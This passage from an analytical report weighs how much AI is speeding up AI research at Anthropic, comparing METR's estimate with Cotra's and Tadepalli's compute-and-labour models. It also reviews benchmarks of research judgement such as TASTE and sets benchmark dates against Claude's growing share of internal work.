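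METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's role, and METR had no decisive evidence. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the first gains in late 2025.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates what a doubling would require. Capability depends on both training compute and methods, so if compute stays on its old trend, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes researchers and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips keeps growing at its earlier rate, researchers have to work faster by the square of that, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which raises Cotra's estimate to roughly tenfold today. Cotra calls this estimate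 very uncertain, though it is surprisingly close to the results of the Slack polls.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, rejects the assumption about chips. Tadepalli uses a model of research by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many experiments to run, and the company has a strong reason to give them K times as much computing. If it does, progress speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a log scale, AI contributes 55% of the speedup and computing 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI and 36% for research computing, leaving 20% for everything else.

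The argument also changes the estimate of how much AI must have raised researchers' productivity. In this model, doubling software progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if research computing stays the same, but only twice as much if computing also doubles.

METR's public conclusions don't rule this out. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but Tadepalli points out that it did not rule out faster growth in the compute used for experiments. Staff comments also support this possibility. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, quotes one researcher as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on code. Another talked about being able to "spam 10 ideas".

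Tadepalli assumes that each extra unit of computing costs the same. This is probably false, because running more experiments eventually leaves fewer chips for training models or serving customers. If the cost rises steeply, the company buys less computing and AI's share of the credit is larger. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of an extra unit rose about 2.5-fold each time computing doubled.

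A model that gave labour 90% of the weight would also bring the figure back near METR's. Tadepalli doubts this because laboratories spend less on staff than on research computing. Anthropic's spending in 2025 fits that pattern, and its total computing bill nearly quadrupled between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. But the argument holds only if research computing grew faster than its earlier trend, and two totals aren't enough to establish that.

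The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought extra chips only because AI gave its researchers more ideas to test, then without AI it would have had neither the extra ideas nor the extra chips. METR's 80% could be right if AI gets credit for both, and Tadepalli's 44% could be right as a measure of AI's direct contribution. A benchmark score is better compared with the direct contribution, since it doesn't include the effect of any computing the model's owner decides to buy.

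### Choosing what to work on

METR found that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". One possible obstacle is poor judgement about which research is worth doing. Public tests suggest that models are much worse at judging this than at engineering.

In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton of Anthropic had models choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. Stronger models did no better than weaker ones. Wang reran the test in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026)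 that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

These results seem to conflict with Claude's 64% on Anthropic's next-step test because the two tests involve quite different decisions. During a research session, the model can see what has already failed, and many sensible next steps are small. Judging a proposal requires forecasting months of work that nobody has started. Experts also disagree about proposals, which is why the human figure is 77% rather than close to 100%.

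*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests judgement without relying on experts' labels. Six models read research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals across four fields, which the researchers compared with papers published in those fields in 2026. The models often chose the right tasks and methods but rarely the concrete approaches that people pursued. This measure is questionable because it penalises original ideas. But when experts compared proposals and papers without knowing which were which, the AI proposals fell furthest behind on expected success, and those that resembled no human paper did worst.

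Coding scores may be a poor measure of research judgement. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) introduces a test of this judgement, TASTE-BENCH, and compares 11 models' scores on it with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. GPT-5.5 ranked second on TASTE-BENCH and eighth on SWE-bench Verified. The two sets of scores were positively correlated, but with so few models the 95% interval for the correlation ran from 0.04 to 0.89, so the two abilities could be almost unrelated or closely linked. Newer benchmarks such as *rTaste* (2026) and *TasteVal* (2026) also test research judgement separately from execution.

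### Comparing the dates

| Date | Benchmark results | Reports from inside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Capability index speeds up in April; best agents reproduce about 20% of papers | |
| Late 2025 to early 2026 | Agents saturate the paper-reproduction test | AECI growth speeds up from October; Claude scores 51% on next steps in November |
| February and March 2026 | Best PostTrainBench score is 23% | Claude leads under 1% of the work |
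| April 2026 | | Claude scores 64% on next steps |
| August 2026 | Best PaperBench Code-Dev score is 93%; best TASTE score is 60% | Claude leads 26% of the work |
| November 2026 | Newer models score near or below chance on TASTE | METR publishes its estimate of a doubled pace |

The first row shows that benchmark scores can start rising faster without help from AI systems doing research. Epoch AI's index accelerated almost two years before Claude led even 1% of Anthropic's work, and reasoning models are the more likely explanation.

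The next two rows support part of the criticism of tests based on papers. Agents had reached the ceiling on paper reproduction by about the time Claude led less than 1% of the work at Anthropic. Anyone who used that score to measure how much research an AI could take over would have greatly overestimated it. The score also could not rise any further during the following six months, when Claude's share grew most.

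But Anthropic's internal tests on kernels and training code were nearly saturated at the same time. Those tasks came from the work of producing models, yet they were no better at predicting the 1%. The problem may therefore be short, well-defined tasks in general, whether they come from a paper or a training run. PostTrainBench was still far from saturated in March, but it was newer and harder, and a score of 23% on it can't be read as 23% of a job.

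Saturation of the older tests may have been an early sign that agents were about to become useful, since Claude's share began to rise steeply within months of scores reaching the ceiling. Companies need time to trust agents and reorganise work around them. dprkay expects a fairly long delay between a model becoming available and affecting research.

The timing therefore doesn't show whether paper-style tests mislead more than pipeline tests do. Nearly every measure of AI rose during 2026, so almost any benchmark with room to improve would seem to track Claude's share. Two readings of that share, both from one company, are too few to distinguish a useful benchmark from a useless one. OpenAI's loss record doesn't resolve this either, because its acceleration from February could have come from delayed human research.

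A better test would compare the share of work AI leads at several laboratories, measured monthly for each type of work, with the same models' scores on both kinds of benchmark. If AI came to lead most data work while its data-curation scores rose and its paper scores stayed flat, that would be strong evidence against the paper tests. The comparison would also need benchmarks on which models still have room to improve, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.
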